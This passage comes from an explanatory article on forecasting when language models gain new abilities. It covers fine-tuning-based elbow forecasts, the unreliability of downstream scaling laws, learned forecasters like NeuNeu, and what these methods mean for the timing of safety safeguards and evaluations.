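where D is here the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the few-shot elbow, they set D to the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

In a made-up case with α = 1, suppose that models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.13 nats, and those fine-tuned on 500 examples at 2.01. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the elbow by about 0.12 nats. Five demonstrations are two further tenfold reductions below 500, so the forecast is that models will start to succeed with few-shot prompting at about 1.77 nats. No model in the experiment has to reach that loss. (In practice, Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together instead of locating each elbow first.)

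They tested this on snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curves to a 3-billion-parameter model that was at or near chance on all four, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts of the elbow were within 0.1 nats of the actual value.

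They then removed the later snapshots to find how early they could forecast the ability successfully. The table compares the compute used to train the first model that showed the ability with the compute used to train the best model needed for a successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Compute ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

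The GSM8K result is a little less secure, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded. The definition of success is also generous for forecasts over such short distances. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes nearly three times the compute, so a forecast could be off by almost the whole distance it covered and still count as a success. Many of the errors were well under 0.1 nats, though.

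Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. All the Llama 2 models scored close to zero on it, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. The researchers estimated that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the estimate because Meta never trained one that large.

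There is no agreed explanation for why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pre-training would bring about anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has but does not use when prompted. The method also needs training examples of the task, and Snell and colleagues expect it to work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

### How often forecasts fail

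Published forecasts tend to concern tasks that someone had reason to think were predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved as the usual formula requires, following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose sharply after a flat stretch.

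A task can count as a failure here and still be predictable. A curve that stays flat and then rises does not fit a straight line, but it might fit the S-shaped curve that Bhagia and colleagues use. Lourie and colleagues also found that results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to show no trend because the models being compared had losses that were too similar.

Their other findings are harder to dismiss. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. The choice of text for measuring loss could even change which training data looked better. On CoQA, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve faster than those trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

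Poor tuning may have caused some of the trouble. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, chosen before training). With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned small model gives a misleading starting point for the curve.

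This makes forecasts of the loss more reliable, but it does not show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, but note that those abilities can be hard to predict. A developer can then compare two designs by their loss without knowing which new abilities the better one will have.

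Another 2026 method gives up on simple formulas. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Michael Hu, Jane Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network called NeuNeu on the records of 144 training runs. It receives a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of ordinary text, and forecasts the remaining scores. (Shengding Hu led the work on PassUntil.)

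On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, even though those curves were given the true future loss. On model families outside the training data, the errors of the S-shaped curves were about four times as large as on familiar ones, while NeuNeu remained the most accurate. Its uncertainty ranges, meant to contain 80% of results, contained 78%. However, NeuNeu works only once training has begun, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters. The average error over 66 tasks is also little evidence of how well it predicts the rare task on which a score suddenly rises.

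### When progress comes from something other than scale

All these methods are hard to apply when developers change how they make models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) base their recommendations on fixed training data and expect research on better data to need different techniques. Snell and colleagues do not know whether their law would apply to a very different architecture or to models trained by distillation.

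Post-training is a bigger problem for prediction. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to greatly improve a model's mathematical ability after pre-training had ended, so a curve fitted to pre-training loss could not have predicted the gain. The observational method can account for such changes, but only after someone has tested the improved model.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts how high the best models score for a given amount of pre-training compute, instead of forecasting a typical score. It estimates this upper boundary from a pool of models that developers have refined in different ways. Their scores vary widely because post-training often brings out latent abilities. The boundary reflects what developers have achieved with that compute so far, so its usefulness for forecasting depends on whether it stays stable as their methods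 improve.

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer. Amin reports that giving GPT-5.4 more computation per answer, with the same weights, raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score predicted. So a forecast has to specify how people will run the model as well as how its developers trained it.

### What safety policies can rely on

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that accurate forecasts of future capabilities are important for safety, and hoped it would become common to register such forecasts before large training runs. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the reasons to predict what a model will be able to do. If a developer has to have safeguards ready before a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it needs enough advance notice to build those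 safeguards.

The record does not justify relying on forecasts alone to anticipate new abilities. The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it concerned programming problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve. For abilities that existing models show no sign of, the best method, from Snell and colleagues, predicted only as far as models trained with about four times the compute. A developer whose next model uses ten times as much could therefore produce a new ability before the method could predict it. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may need far more notice than their method gives.

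A forecast that predicts an ability too early leads a developer to spend money on safeguards before they are needed, while one that predicts it too late leaves a dangerous model without them. Accelerated emergence and post-training that the forecaster did not expect both make forecasts too late. Chance differences between training runs can cause errors in either direction, so a single small model's failure on a test is weak evidence that the next size up will be safe. Developers would therefore be prudent to act on the early end of a forecast's range.

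Forecasts are more useful for deciding when to test. Developers could use a method like NeuNeu during a training run to predict when a score is about to rise, and then test snapshots more often. But testing a model only by prompting can miss abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Snell and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can be enough to make a model succeed at a task where it scored at chance when prompted. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, so for open models the relevant threshold is the one for success after fine-tuning, which is lower than the one for prompting. Rare successes also matter when an attacker can try thousands of times and check automatically which attempt worked, as with some software exploits. In these cases, developers can measure pass rates and fine-tuned performance to detect a danger in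 the current model, as well as one that may come with the next.
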